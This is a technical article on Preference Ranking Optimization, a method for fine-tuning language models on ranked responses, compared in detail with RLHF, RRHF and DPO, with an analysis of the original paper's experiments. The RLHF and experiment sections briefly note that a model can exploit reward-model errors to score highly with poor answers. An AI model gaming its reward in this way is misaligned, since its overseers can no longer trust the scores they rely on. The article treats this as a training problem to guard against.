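# Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO): training language models on ranked responses

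## Learning from ranked responses before PRO

Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) fine-tunes a language model on lists of responses ranked from best to worst, without reinforcement learning. Song, Yu and colleagues at Peking University and Alibaba Group proposed it in June 2023 in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. Their revised version appeared in March 2024 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence.

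Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. PRO and its closest predecessors fine-tune a model by raising the log-probabilities of some responses and lowering those of others.

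### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In early 2023, the standard way to make a language model follow human preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known version, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), has three stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the written answer, summed over its tokens.

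In the second stage, labelers ranked several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Rankings are easier to collect than scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, reported that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

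Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes responses to fresh samples of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model and $\pi$ the language model in training. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price the language model can wander into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, and collect high scores for poor answers.

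RLHF worked, and it had an advantage over SFT because a reward model can score responses that nobody demonstrated. The complaints were about its third stage. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *RRHF* that PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the language model, the reward model, a frozen reference copy for the drift penalty, and a value model that estimates the expected reward so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an average one. PPO also has many settings to tune, and it is slow because the language model has to write new text throughout training. When Yuan and colleagues sampled during training with their own, simpler method, a run took about 30 hours. On the same eight graphics processors, sampling beforehand took 4–6 hours and training then took another 4–6.

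Later reinforcement learning methods removed part of this burden. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors to PPO, RLOO and GRPO, that drop the value model and compare each response with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Neither was available for language models in spring 2023, and several groups looked for a supervised loss that could replace the third stage entirely.

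### From pairs to whole rankings

All of these losses start from a formula that turns scores into the probability of a preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Take scores of 2 and 1. The first response then wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same answer. To train a reward model, one minimizes $-\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ over the pairs that labelers have judged. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the labeler agreed with the scores and 1.31 if the labeler preferred the other response.

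The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a ranking of any length by repeated choice: pick the best item from the whole set, remove it, pick the best of what remains, and go on until one item is left. For $n$ responses in the order $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n$,

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{r_i}}$$

Suppose responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. Once A is removed, B comes ahead of C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73, about 0.49, while the reverse order has probability 0.02. With two responses, the product has a single factor, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

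*Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains that maximizing this probability over the observed rankings gives the loss known as ListMLE in learning to rank, the field concerned with ordering items such as search results. Ziegler and colleagues applied part of this loss to language models early on. They had labelers pick the best of four responses and trained the reward model to maximize the probability of that pick, which is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product.

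The model assumes Luce's choice axiom. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) explains that under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. This is a strong assumption for responses sampled from a language model, because samples are often near-copies of each other. If response A has a score of 2 and response C has a score of 0, C comes first 12% of the time. Adding a second copy of A cuts C's chance to 6%, although a labeler who sees that the two copies are the same has no new reason to reject C.

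### RRHF: a penalty for each pair in the wrong order

Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University posted RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) in April 2023. They collect several responses to each prompt before training starts. The responses can come from the model itself, a stronger model such as ChatGPT, or people. A reward model or human labelers then rank them.

The language model scores each response by its average log-probability per token:

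$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \log P_\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The division by the length $|y_i|$ matters because every extra token lowers the total, so a plain sum would favor short responses. The ranking loss is then a hinge penalty on every pair:

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{r_i<r_j} \max(0,\; p_i-p_j)$$

Here $r_i<r_j$ means that response $j$ is the better one. A pair adds to the loss only when the model gives the worse response the higher score, and the amount added is the difference between the two scores. Suppose the best, middle and worst responses have average log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.0 and −1.5. Only the best and middle responses are in the wrong order, so the loss is 0.2. Training raises the best response's score and lowers the middle one's until they cross, after which the ranking loss is zero, however narrow the lead. Earlier work on summarization had required a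 minimum lead that grew with the difference in rank. Yuan and colleagues left this out because results were good without it and tuning it took time.

A second term, $L_{\mathrm{ft}}$, is the ordinary SFT loss on the response with the highest reward. The total loss is the sum $L_{\mathrm{rank}}+L_{\mathrm{ft}}$. Weighting the ranking term by 10 or 100 made preliminary results worse. The method uses no drift penalty or reference model, and Yuan and colleagues say it adds 30 lines to existing SFT code.

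RRHF uses the reward model's ordering of the full list, but it applies that ordering one pair of responses at a time and ignores how far apart their rewards are.

### DPO: a logistic loss against a reference model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) followed in May 2023, from Stanford. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did not design a new ranking loss. They started from the RLHF objective above and asked what its exact solution looks like. For any reward function $r$, the best possible model is

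$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the frozen SFT model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But one can turn the equation around and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

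The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the language model alone. Write $s(y)$ for the reward that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, implies for a response:

$$s(y) = \beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

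$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\right)$$

At the start of training, the model $\pi_\theta$ equals the reference model, both implied rewards are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowers that of the other by 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the argument of $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Unlike the hinge loss in RRHF, the logistic loss never reaches zero, so a correctly ordered pair still contributes a gradient, which shrinks as the gap between the implied rewards widens.

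DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it, relative to the reference model, so a pair's influence fades as the model learns to order it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the other without this weighting, and on summarization the model broke down into repeating single words.

DPO needs a reference model's log-probabilities for every response, but using them builds the drift penalty of RLHF into the loss. DPO became the starting point for a family of methods that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls "direct alignment algorithms". These methods take gradient steps directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

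Nothing in the derivation restricts it to pairs. In Appendix A.3 of their paper, Rafailov and colleagues put the same expression for the reward into the Plackett-Luce formula. $Z(x)$ cancels again, because it multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction. Writing $s_k$ for the implied reward $s(y_k)$ of the response in place $k$, the loss for a ranking of $K$ responses is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

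Rafailov and colleagues sketched a listwise loss for language models, including a reference model, a month before PRO, but ran no experiments with it. Later work still uses the link between the pairwise and listwise forms. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) starts from a Plackett-Luce ranking and recovers DPO by setting the ranking's length to two.

### Ranked lists cut into pairs

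Rankings of more than two responses were available before PRO. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which was faster than judging separate pairs. OpenAI then split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for a list of four and 36 for a list of nine, and trained the reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. Pairs from one list are strongly correlated, and when the InstructGPT team first shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step.

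Splitting a ranking into pairs loses no information about the order, since the full set of pairs determines the list. But it treats the pairs as independent judgments, which they aren't. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 from before, three independent Bradley-Terry comparisons would be circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, or the reverse) about 13% of the time, whereas a ranking can't be circular.

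In January 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao) compared the statistical efficiency of splitting rankings into pairs with that of using them whole. It proved that if labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model, both approaches converge on the true reward, and using whole rankings gives an estimate with lower variance when there is enough data. This is a reason to expect some gain from whole rankings, but not a large one. The proof assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features, and it covers reward models, not language models trained directly on rankings.

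Song and colleagues argued that SFT learns from the best response and discards the others, while RLHF compares two responses at a time. In their AAAI abstract, they object that "multiple sampling is reduced to pair-wise contrast". They proposed training the language model itself on the whole ranking, contrasting each response with every response ranked below it.

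## The PRO loss and how it differs from RRHF and DPO

### From a pair to the whole list

Song and colleagues start from the pairwise loss of reward-model training and replace the reward model with the language model. The language model then both writes responses and scores them with its own probabilities. The PRO score $p_k$ of response $y_k$ is its average log-probability per token, the same score RRHF uses.

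If $y_1$ is better than $y_2$, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on these two scores:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{p_1}}{e^{p_1}+e^{p_2}}$$

The next step adds more responses. Song and colleagues borrow the form of InfoNCE, a loss from image recognition research that trains a network to pick one matching item out of a crowd of others. The best response now competes with all the rest at once:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{p_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{p_i}}$$

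This raises the first response relative to the others, but the order of the others has no effect on it. So the last step repeats the contrast. Drop the best response, set the second against everything below it, and continue until two are left:

$$L_{\mathrm{list}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{p_i}}$$

A list of $n$ responses gives $n-1$ contrasts. The best response appears in only one of them, as the positive example, while the worst is a negative example in every contrast.

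$L_{\mathrm{list}}$ is the negative log of the Plackett-Luce probability computed from PRO's scores, which makes it ListMLE. Song and colleagues remark that their formula is surprisingly similar to the Plackett-Luce model, but it is the same formula. Plackett-Luce traditionally gives each item in a fixed set its own parameter, while PRO uses one network to score any response to any prompt. De Vries and colleagues describe this as treating the language model itself as the Plackett-Luce ranker.

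Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) state in a proposition in *LiPO* that their general framework for ranking losses, when used with the ListMLE loss, is equivalent both to the listwise form of DPO and to PRO. The equivalence applies only to the loss function, because their framework scores responses with DPO's implied rewards, which need a reference model, unlike PRO's scores.

### What the score measures

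Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and it equals $e^{-p}$ for a text with average log-probability $p$. So the quantity $e^{p_k}$ in the PRO loss is one over the perplexity of response $k$. With two responses, the loss becomes

$$L = \log\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_1}{\mathrm{PPL}_2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}_1$ belongs to the better response.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two perplexities, so doubling both leaves it unchanged, even though the model has become worse at writing either response. The ratio must also change a lot before the loss becomes small. For a loss of 0.1, the worse response needs a perplexity about 9.5 times that of the better one. If the better response has a perplexity of 3.3, the worse one must reach about 32. When both responses are 100 tokens long, this corresponds to a gap of 225 in total log-probability.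 DPO with $\beta=0.1$ reaches the same loss when the gap has grown by 22.5 from its starting value.

The model can easily widen the gap by making the worse response very unlikely, and nothing in $L_{\mathrm{list}}$ keeps the better one fluent.

### The SFT term

Song and colleagues therefore add the ordinary supervised loss on the best response:

$$L_{\mathrm{PRO}} = L_{\mathrm{list}} + w\,L_{\mathrm{SFT}}, \qquad w = 0.05\,(n-1)^2$$

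The weight, written $\beta$ in the PRO paper but unrelated to DPO's $\beta$, is 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three, 0.45 for four and 0.8 for five.

The strength of the $L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ term depends on whether it is summed or averaged over tokens. The first version of the paper writes it as a sum, whereas PRO scores are averages. The AAAI version describes it only as the negative log-likelihood loss of the top candidate, which could mean either.

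When two responses have equal scores and the better one has 100 tokens, the contrast raises the better response's score with a gradient of 0.5. The score is an average over the 100 tokens, so each token's log-probability gets a gradient of 0.005. The SFT term adds 0.05 per token if it is a sum, which is ten times the contrast's gradient, or 0.0005 if it is an average, which is a tenth of it. With five equally scored responses, the averaged SFT term's gradient on the best response equals that of the contrasts, and the summed term's gradient is 100 times as large.

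The formula in the first version makes PRO mostly SFT on the best response, with a small correction from the ranking. Under the other reading, the ranking is the main influence on training when the lists are short.

RRHF has the same imbalance to a greater degree, because its SFT term is a sum with a weight of 1. This may partly explain why Yuan and colleagues found that their trained models' rewards came close to the highest reward among the sampled responses, and concluded that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling. They also maintain that the ranking loss is necessary.

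### One list under three losses

Suppose a model gives scores of −1.2, −1.0 and −1.1 to the responses that the labeler ranked first, second and third, so that the best response has the lowest score.

In PRO's first contrast, the exponentials of the scores are 0.301, 0.368 and 0.333. The best response's share is 0.301/1.002, or 0.30, which adds 1.20 to the loss. In the second contrast, the middle response's share is 0.368/0.701, or 0.52, which adds 0.64. The plain PRO loss is the sum, about 1.85. If all three scores were equal, the loss would be $\ln 6$, or 1.79.

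RRHF's hinge loss penalizes only the pairs in the wrong order. The first and second responses add 0.2, the first and third add 0.1, and the second and third add nothing, so the loss is 0.3.

The three scores don't affect DPO's loss at the start of training, because every implied reward is still zero. The listwise form of the loss therefore starts at $\ln 6$ for any three responses.

The gradients differ more than you would expect from the totals. For each response, the table gives the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that response's score and the direction in which training moves the score. It omits the SFT terms.

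| | PRO | RRHF | DPO, listwise form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.85 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| Ranked first | up 0.70 | up 2 | up 0.67 |
| Ranked second | up 0.11 | down 1 | up 0.17 |
| Ranked third | down 0.81 | down 1 | down 0.83 |

RRHF lowers the second response's score because it is higher than the first's. PRO raises it slightly, even though it is the highest of the three, because the first contrast lowers it by 0.37 and the second raises it by 0.47. The first response's score rises much faster, so it still overtakes the second. Once the order is correct, RRHF's ranking loss is zero, while PRO's loss continues to widen the gaps.

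A listwise loss also differs from the sum of the pairwise losses. In this example, the logistic losses over the three pairs add up to 2.19, while the listwise loss is 1.85. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* that a Plackett-Luce loss on DPO-style scores reduces to DPO when there is a single comparison, but generally differs from the sum of the pairwise DPO losses when there are several.

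### The dynamic temperature

The plain loss depends on the order of the responses, not on how much better one is than another. Song and colleagues considered this a flaw when some responses are nearly as good as the positive example. They optionally rescale each contrast with scores from a separate reward model, "slightly penalizing" a near-tie and "heavily penalizing" a much worse response.

Write $r_k$ for the reward-model score of response $k$. In contrast $k$, each negative response $i$ gets the temperature

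$$T_k^i = \frac{1}{r_k-r_i}$$

and the positive response gets the smallest of these temperatures. The loss divides every PRO score by its temperature before taking the exponential. Dividing by $T_k^i$ is the same as multiplying by the reward gap, so each negative response's score is multiplied by its own gap, and the positive response's score by the largest gap.

With two responses, this works as intended. Both scores are multiplied by the reward gap $g$, so the loss is $\log(1+e^{-g(p_1-p_2)})$. If the better response has a PRO score of −1.2 and the worse one has −1.0, the push on the worse response is 0.26 when the gap is 0.5 and 1.94 when the gap is 3.

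With three or more responses, the published formula can do the opposite. Keep the PRO scores of −1.2, −1.0 and −1.1, and let the reward model give 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0. The second response is then a near-tie with the first, and the third is far worse. In the first contrast:

| Response | PRO score | Multiplier | Scaled score | Share | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.2 | 3.0 | −3.6 | 0.04 | up 2.88 |
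| Second | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.90 | down 0.45 |
| Third | −1.1 | 3.0 | −3.3 | 0.05 | down 0.16 |

The near-tie receives a larger penalty than the bad response. Without the temperature, the two penalties in this contrast would have been 0.37 and 0.33, so the temperature increases the near-tie's penalty and halves the bad response's.

This happens because log-probabilities are negative. Multiplying −1.0 by a small gap moves it toward zero, so the near-tied response gets a high scaled score and takes up most of the sum in the denominator. Within a contrast, the push on a negative response is proportional to $g\,e^{gp}$, where $g$ is its gap and $p$ its PRO score. For a PRO score of −1, the push rises until the gap reaches 1 and then falls. Whether the scaling works as intended therefore depends on the reward model's units. If all the reward scores in the example are divided by ten, the two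 pushes become 0.02 and 0.09, and the response with the larger gap gets the larger push, as intended.

The second contrast has only two responses left, and the temperature works as intended there. This contrast pushes the second response up by 1.09 and the third down by the same amount. Over both contrasts, the net push is 0.64 up for the second response and 1.26 down for the third. The reversal therefore weakens the intended effect in this example, but the worst response still gets the largest downward push.

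Multiplying the difference $p_i-p_k$ by the gap, instead of multiplying each score separately, would avoid the problem. The pushes in the first contrast would then be 0.16 on the nearly tied response and 1.17 on the bad one.

In lists of three or more, the separate multipliers also provide some of the push toward likely text that otherwise comes only from the SFT term, which may be useful. The plain loss does not change when all the PRO scores rise by the same amount. With the temperature, raising all the scores in a contrast equally never increases the loss, and it lowers the loss whenever the gaps differ, because the positive response always has the largest multiplier.

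### Where the three methods part

| | PRO | RRHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | None | None | Frozen starting model |
| Length averaging | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranking loss | ListMLE | Hinge on each pair | Logistic on a pair, or ListMLE in the listwise form |
| SFT term | Weight $0.05(n-1)^2$ | Weight 1 | None in the loss |
| Reward gaps | Only with the temperature | Not used | Not used |

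The biggest difference between PRO and DPO is that DPO uses a reference model and PRO doesn't. DPO scores a response by how much training has changed its probability, so all responses start with the same score. PRO uses the probability itself, so a bland stock answer can start with a high score because it is easy to predict. If labelers ranked that answer low, some of the training goes toward undoing its initial advantage.

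Dropping the reference model also removes the penalty for drifting from it. A loss like PRO's can still be derived from a reinforcement learning objective, though a different one from DPO's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives such a loss for pairs and for full rankings. Maximum-entropy learning gives the model a bonus for keeping its probabilities spread out, instead of penalizing drift. The reward implied by the best model $\pi^*$ is then $\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The constant cancels, as it does in DPO. This reward uses the total log-probability, so PRO's division by length doesn't follow from the derivation.

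Dividing by response length changes the size of the gradient on each token's log-probability. If all the responses in a list have 100 tokens, $L_{\mathrm{list}}$ is the listwise DPO loss with $\beta=0.01$ and no reference model. If one response has 50 tokens and another has 200, gradients of equal size on their scores give each token in the shorter response a gradient four times as large.

DPO does supervised training before preference training. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first train one on the preferred responses and use it as the reference. PRO combines supervised and preference training in a single stage, which saves a training run and the memory for a separate reference model. However, PRO requires choosing the weight $w$, and this choice matters a good deal, as the calculation above shows.

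### Are fewer contrasts more efficient?

In an appendix, Song and colleagues argue that PRO uses data more efficiently than reward-model training. Reward-model training splits a ranking of $n$ responses into $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, while PRO uses only $n-1$ contrasts, each with more negative examples. For five responses, that is ten pairs compared with four contrasts.

This doesn't work as an argument about computation. Nearly all the computation in a training step goes into running the network on the responses and passing gradients back through it. With either loss, the network processes each of the five responses once. After that, both losses are arithmetic on five numbers, and PRO's four contrasts contain 14 exponentials in total. Yamashita and colleagues timed a more demanding listwise loss, which adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every full ranking compatible with a partial one. With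 eight responses per prompt, using it in place of GRPO's objective added less than 0.1% to training time on coding tasks.

The argument could still hold as a statistical claim that a model learns more from the same rankings when the loss uses each one whole. The lower variance that Zhu and colleagues proved for whole rankings gives some support to this claim, but that result is asymptotic, meaning it holds as the number of rankings grows. They also derived error bounds for a limited number of rankings of $K$ items. The bound for whole rankings is worse than the bound for pairs because it grows with $K^2$, a factor the pairwise bound lacks. They attribute this to a loose proof. In their simulation with random three-dimensional features, 10 to 500 rankings, and lists of four and nine items, both estimates converged. Whole rankings gave the smaller error as the data grew, and the advantage was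 larger for nine items than for four.

The last step of PRO's derivation extends the one-against-all contrast, which uses only the winner, to a recursive loss that uses the whole order. Older work on bandits, problems in which a learner chooses what to compare next, supports this step in particular. Under the Plackett-Luce model, *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) found that seeing only the winner of a larger set, rather than the winner of a pair, does not reduce the number of rounds the learner needs to find the best item. Seeing a ranking does help. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), the bound on the number of rounds needed to rank all the items falls in proportion to the number of places each round reveals.

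These theorems concern noisy judgments that follow the Plackett-Luce model. Song and colleagues built their longer lists by adding responses from other models and sorting everything with a reward model. A fixed reward model gives the same order every time, so there is no labeler noise to average out, and the variance results have little bearing on that setting. The proof by Zhu and colleagues also requires scores that are linear in fixed features, and a language model's average log-probability is not. The theory supports using a listwise loss when people rank the responses, but it doesn't predict how much PRO should gain from one.

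### Does alignment become perfect as lists grow?

Song and colleagues claim that as the length of the ranking, $n$, approaches infinity, the model is trained on more and more scored samples and "should continuously become perfectly aligned with human preferences".

The first problem with longer lists is that people struggle to compare many items. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short lists for this reason, and they cite advice to stop at seven. Longer lists need a reward model to rank them, so adding more responses can at most make the trained model agree with the reward model, including its mistakes.

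PRO ranks responses by their average log-probability per token, but a model generates a response according to its total probability. Even with perfect rankings, a model can therefore score the better response higher and still be more likely to generate the worse one. Suppose a good response has 100 tokens and a score of −1.0, and a worse one has 50 tokens and a score of −1.2. PRO orders them correctly, but their total log-probabilities are −100 and −60, so the model is $e^{40}$ times as likely to generate that exact worse response.

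The weight on the SFT term also counts against the claim. The ranking loss's push on the best response is at most 1, because that response is the positive example in only one contrast. The combined push from all the contrasts grows at most in proportion to $n-1$, while the SFT weight grows with $(n-1)^2$. The weight is 0.8 at five responses and reaches 20 at 21 responses, equal to the maximum combined push from all 20 contrasts. This comparison assumes the milder reading, in which the SFT loss is averaged over tokens. With the published weight, PRO would turn into best-of-n SFT as the list grew without limit.

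## The authors' experiments

Song and colleagues tested PRO by using it to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and comparing the result with the same model fine-tuned in other ways. Most of the experiments date from the first version of the paper, in June 2023. The AAAI version added a DPO baseline and dropped a comparison in which people and GPT-4 judged PRO against RRHF.

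### Data and scoring

The training data came from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. Crowdworkers talked with a language model and chose the better of two replies. In one subset they tried to draw out harmful replies, and in the other three (base, online and rejection) they asked for help. These three differ in how Anthropic produced the replies. The four subsets hold about 161,000 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, and Song and colleagues trained on all four subsets at once.

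HH-RLHF has only two responses per prompt. To get longer lists, the team generated extra responses with ChatGPT or with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA that Stanford had fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters then sorted each extended list from best to worst. This ranking replaced the human one, even for the two original responses.

A second reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored the trained models' answers to the test prompts. The team passed its scores through the logistic function to limit extreme values, and the tables give the averages on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score rates a single answer, with 50 corresponding to a raw reward of zero, so the averages are not win rates. The other automatic measure is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with the preferred response in the dataset.

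Song and colleagues used separate reward models for training and grading "to avoid unfairness", but the two are only partly separate. Both come from Open Assistant, an open-source chatbot project, and build on the same family of language models, Pythia. LAION, the organization behind the project, lists a tenth of HH-RLHF among the grading model's training data. The two reward models probably share some mistakes, so a language model that learns to exploit one may also score too well with the other.

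### Scores on the original pairs

The table shows the total reward scores. The first row is SFT on the preferred response, which is best-of-n SFT (BoN) when a reward model picks that response. Chain of Hindsight (CoH) trains a model on good and bad responses placed in one template with opposite keywords.

| Method | Original pairs | Plus an Alpaca response | Plus a ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
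| SFT / BoN | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| CoH | 45.00 | 47.15 | 55.58 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

On the original pairs, PRO leads DPO by 2.6 points and SFT by 6.5. Each prompt has only two responses here, so the lead can't come from training on longer rankings. It must come from other differences between the methods or from how well each was tuned.

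Most of PRO's lead over DPO also comes from the harmlessness prompts, where PRO scores 62.96 and DPO 54.43. Weighted by the number of test prompts, this gap accounts for about 2.3 points of the 2.6-point lead. On the helpful subsets, PRO leads by 4.9 points on online and 0.2 on rejection, and trails by 1.6 on base. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it is largely a matter of politeness and style, whereas helpfulness requires knowledge that a small model lacks.

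The RLHF baseline is suspiciously weak. On the original pairs, RLHF improved on SFT by a tenth of a point. With the ChatGPT responses, it finished 5.2 points below BoN, so if the run started from the BoN model, as is usual, reinforcement learning made the model worse. Song and colleagues see this as consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' observation that RLHF benefits less from tuning than BoN does. A badly tuned run is at least as likely an explanation. The team used trlx, an open-source library, when there were few working public recipes for PPO on language models. Beating this baseline is therefore little evidence that PRO can replace well-run RLHF.

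Alpaca, with no training on HH-RLHF, scores 52.72, which is above SFT, RLHF and RRHF trained on the original pairs and level with DPO. The preferred responses in HH-RLHF are not very good, as scored by the grading model, and LLaMA reaches only a modest score when trained on them. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues later counted HH-RLHF among the datasets that need updating to stay useful for reward modeling as language models improve.

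### Adding a third response

The paper's best evidence for PRO comes from adding one ChatGPT response to each list. PRO then scores 67.97, close to ChatGPT's 68.48, and passes ChatGPT on harmlessness, with 73.08 against 71.44. It beats every other fine-tuned model on all four subsets and leads DPO by 2.9 to 5.3 points.

But most of the improvement came from the better data. Adding the ChatGPT response raised PRO's score by 12.6 points and every other method's by between 9.7 and 15. Plain SFT gained the most, going from 48.83 to 63.83 just by copying the response that the reward model scored highest. Going from BoN to PRO on the same lists adds another 4.1 points. So a seven-billion-parameter model comes close to ChatGPT here largely by learning from ChatGPT's answers, and a simple method achieves most of that improvement.

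Even the 15 points combine the effects of two changes. The extended lists add a new response, and they also replace the labelers' order with that of a reward model closely related to the grader. The tables don't include a run on the original pairs, sorted by the reward model with no response added, which would have separated the two effects.

With an Alpaca response instead, DPO scores 59.27 and PRO 58.72. DPO is ahead on three of the four subsets, and BoN is only 1.1 points behind PRO. Song and colleagues nevertheless write in the caption of the results table that PRO "consistently acquires more reward than all fine-tuned baselines". That was true in the first version, where the table had the same caption but didn't include DPO. For AAAI, they softened the main text to say that PRO beats the baselines or is competitive with them, but left the caption unchanged.

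Song and colleagues describe DPO as a pairwise method, but their description of the baseline omits its settings and how they formed pairs from the lists of three responses. If they trained DPO on only some of the pairs in each list, it had less to learn from than PRO did.

### Removing parts of the loss

In the ablations, the team tested the loss more directly by removing one part of PRO at a time. Each cell gives the reward score, then BLEU.

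| | Original pairs | Plus Alpaca | Plus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 55.35 / 21.54 | 58.72 / 22.11 | 67.97 / 23.07 |
| First contrast only | – | 58.11 / 21.10 | 67.75 / 22.80 |
| No SFT term | 53.25 / 9.85 | 59.71 / 18.29 | 67.84 / 21.84 |
| No temperature | 55.04 / 21.41 | 58.40 / 21.34 | 68.40 / 22.98 |
| Neither | 46.17 / 5.14 | 32.33 / 2.05 | 43.16 / 6.25 |

The second row shows the effect of ranking the responses below the best one, the idea that gives PRO its name. This ranking adds 0.61 points with Alpaca and 0.22 with ChatGPT. Song and colleagues say the drop without it confirms that the full ranking is effective.

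These gains are too small to confirm much. The paper gives one number per setting, with no error bars. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, then an average over 8,552 prompts has a standard error of about 0.3. Differences between training runs add to that. In two of the eight comparisons by subset, the score rose when the later contrasts were removed. But a list of three has only one later contrast, and the team didn't repeat this ablation on longer lists, where the order of the lower-ranked answers might matter more.

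The first contrast helps more when the added response is good. PRO with only that contrast beats BoN by 3.9 points on the ChatGPT lists and by 0.5 on the Alpaca lists. So learning what to avoid does seem to help beyond copying the best answer. The experiments can't show whether a listwise loss is better than a pairwise one, because the team never trained PRO's score with a logistic loss on every pair. RRHF is the closest comparison, but it has a different loss and a much heavier SFT term.

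Removing the SFT term mostly hurts BLEU. On the original pairs, BLEU falls by more than half while the reward drops by only 2.1 points. On the Alpaca lists, the reward rises to 59.71, which is higher than DPO's. The temperature matters even less when the SFT term is present. Removing the temperature lowers the score by 0.3 points on two datasets and raises it by 0.4 on the third, where the resulting model has the highest score of any PRO model in the ablations.

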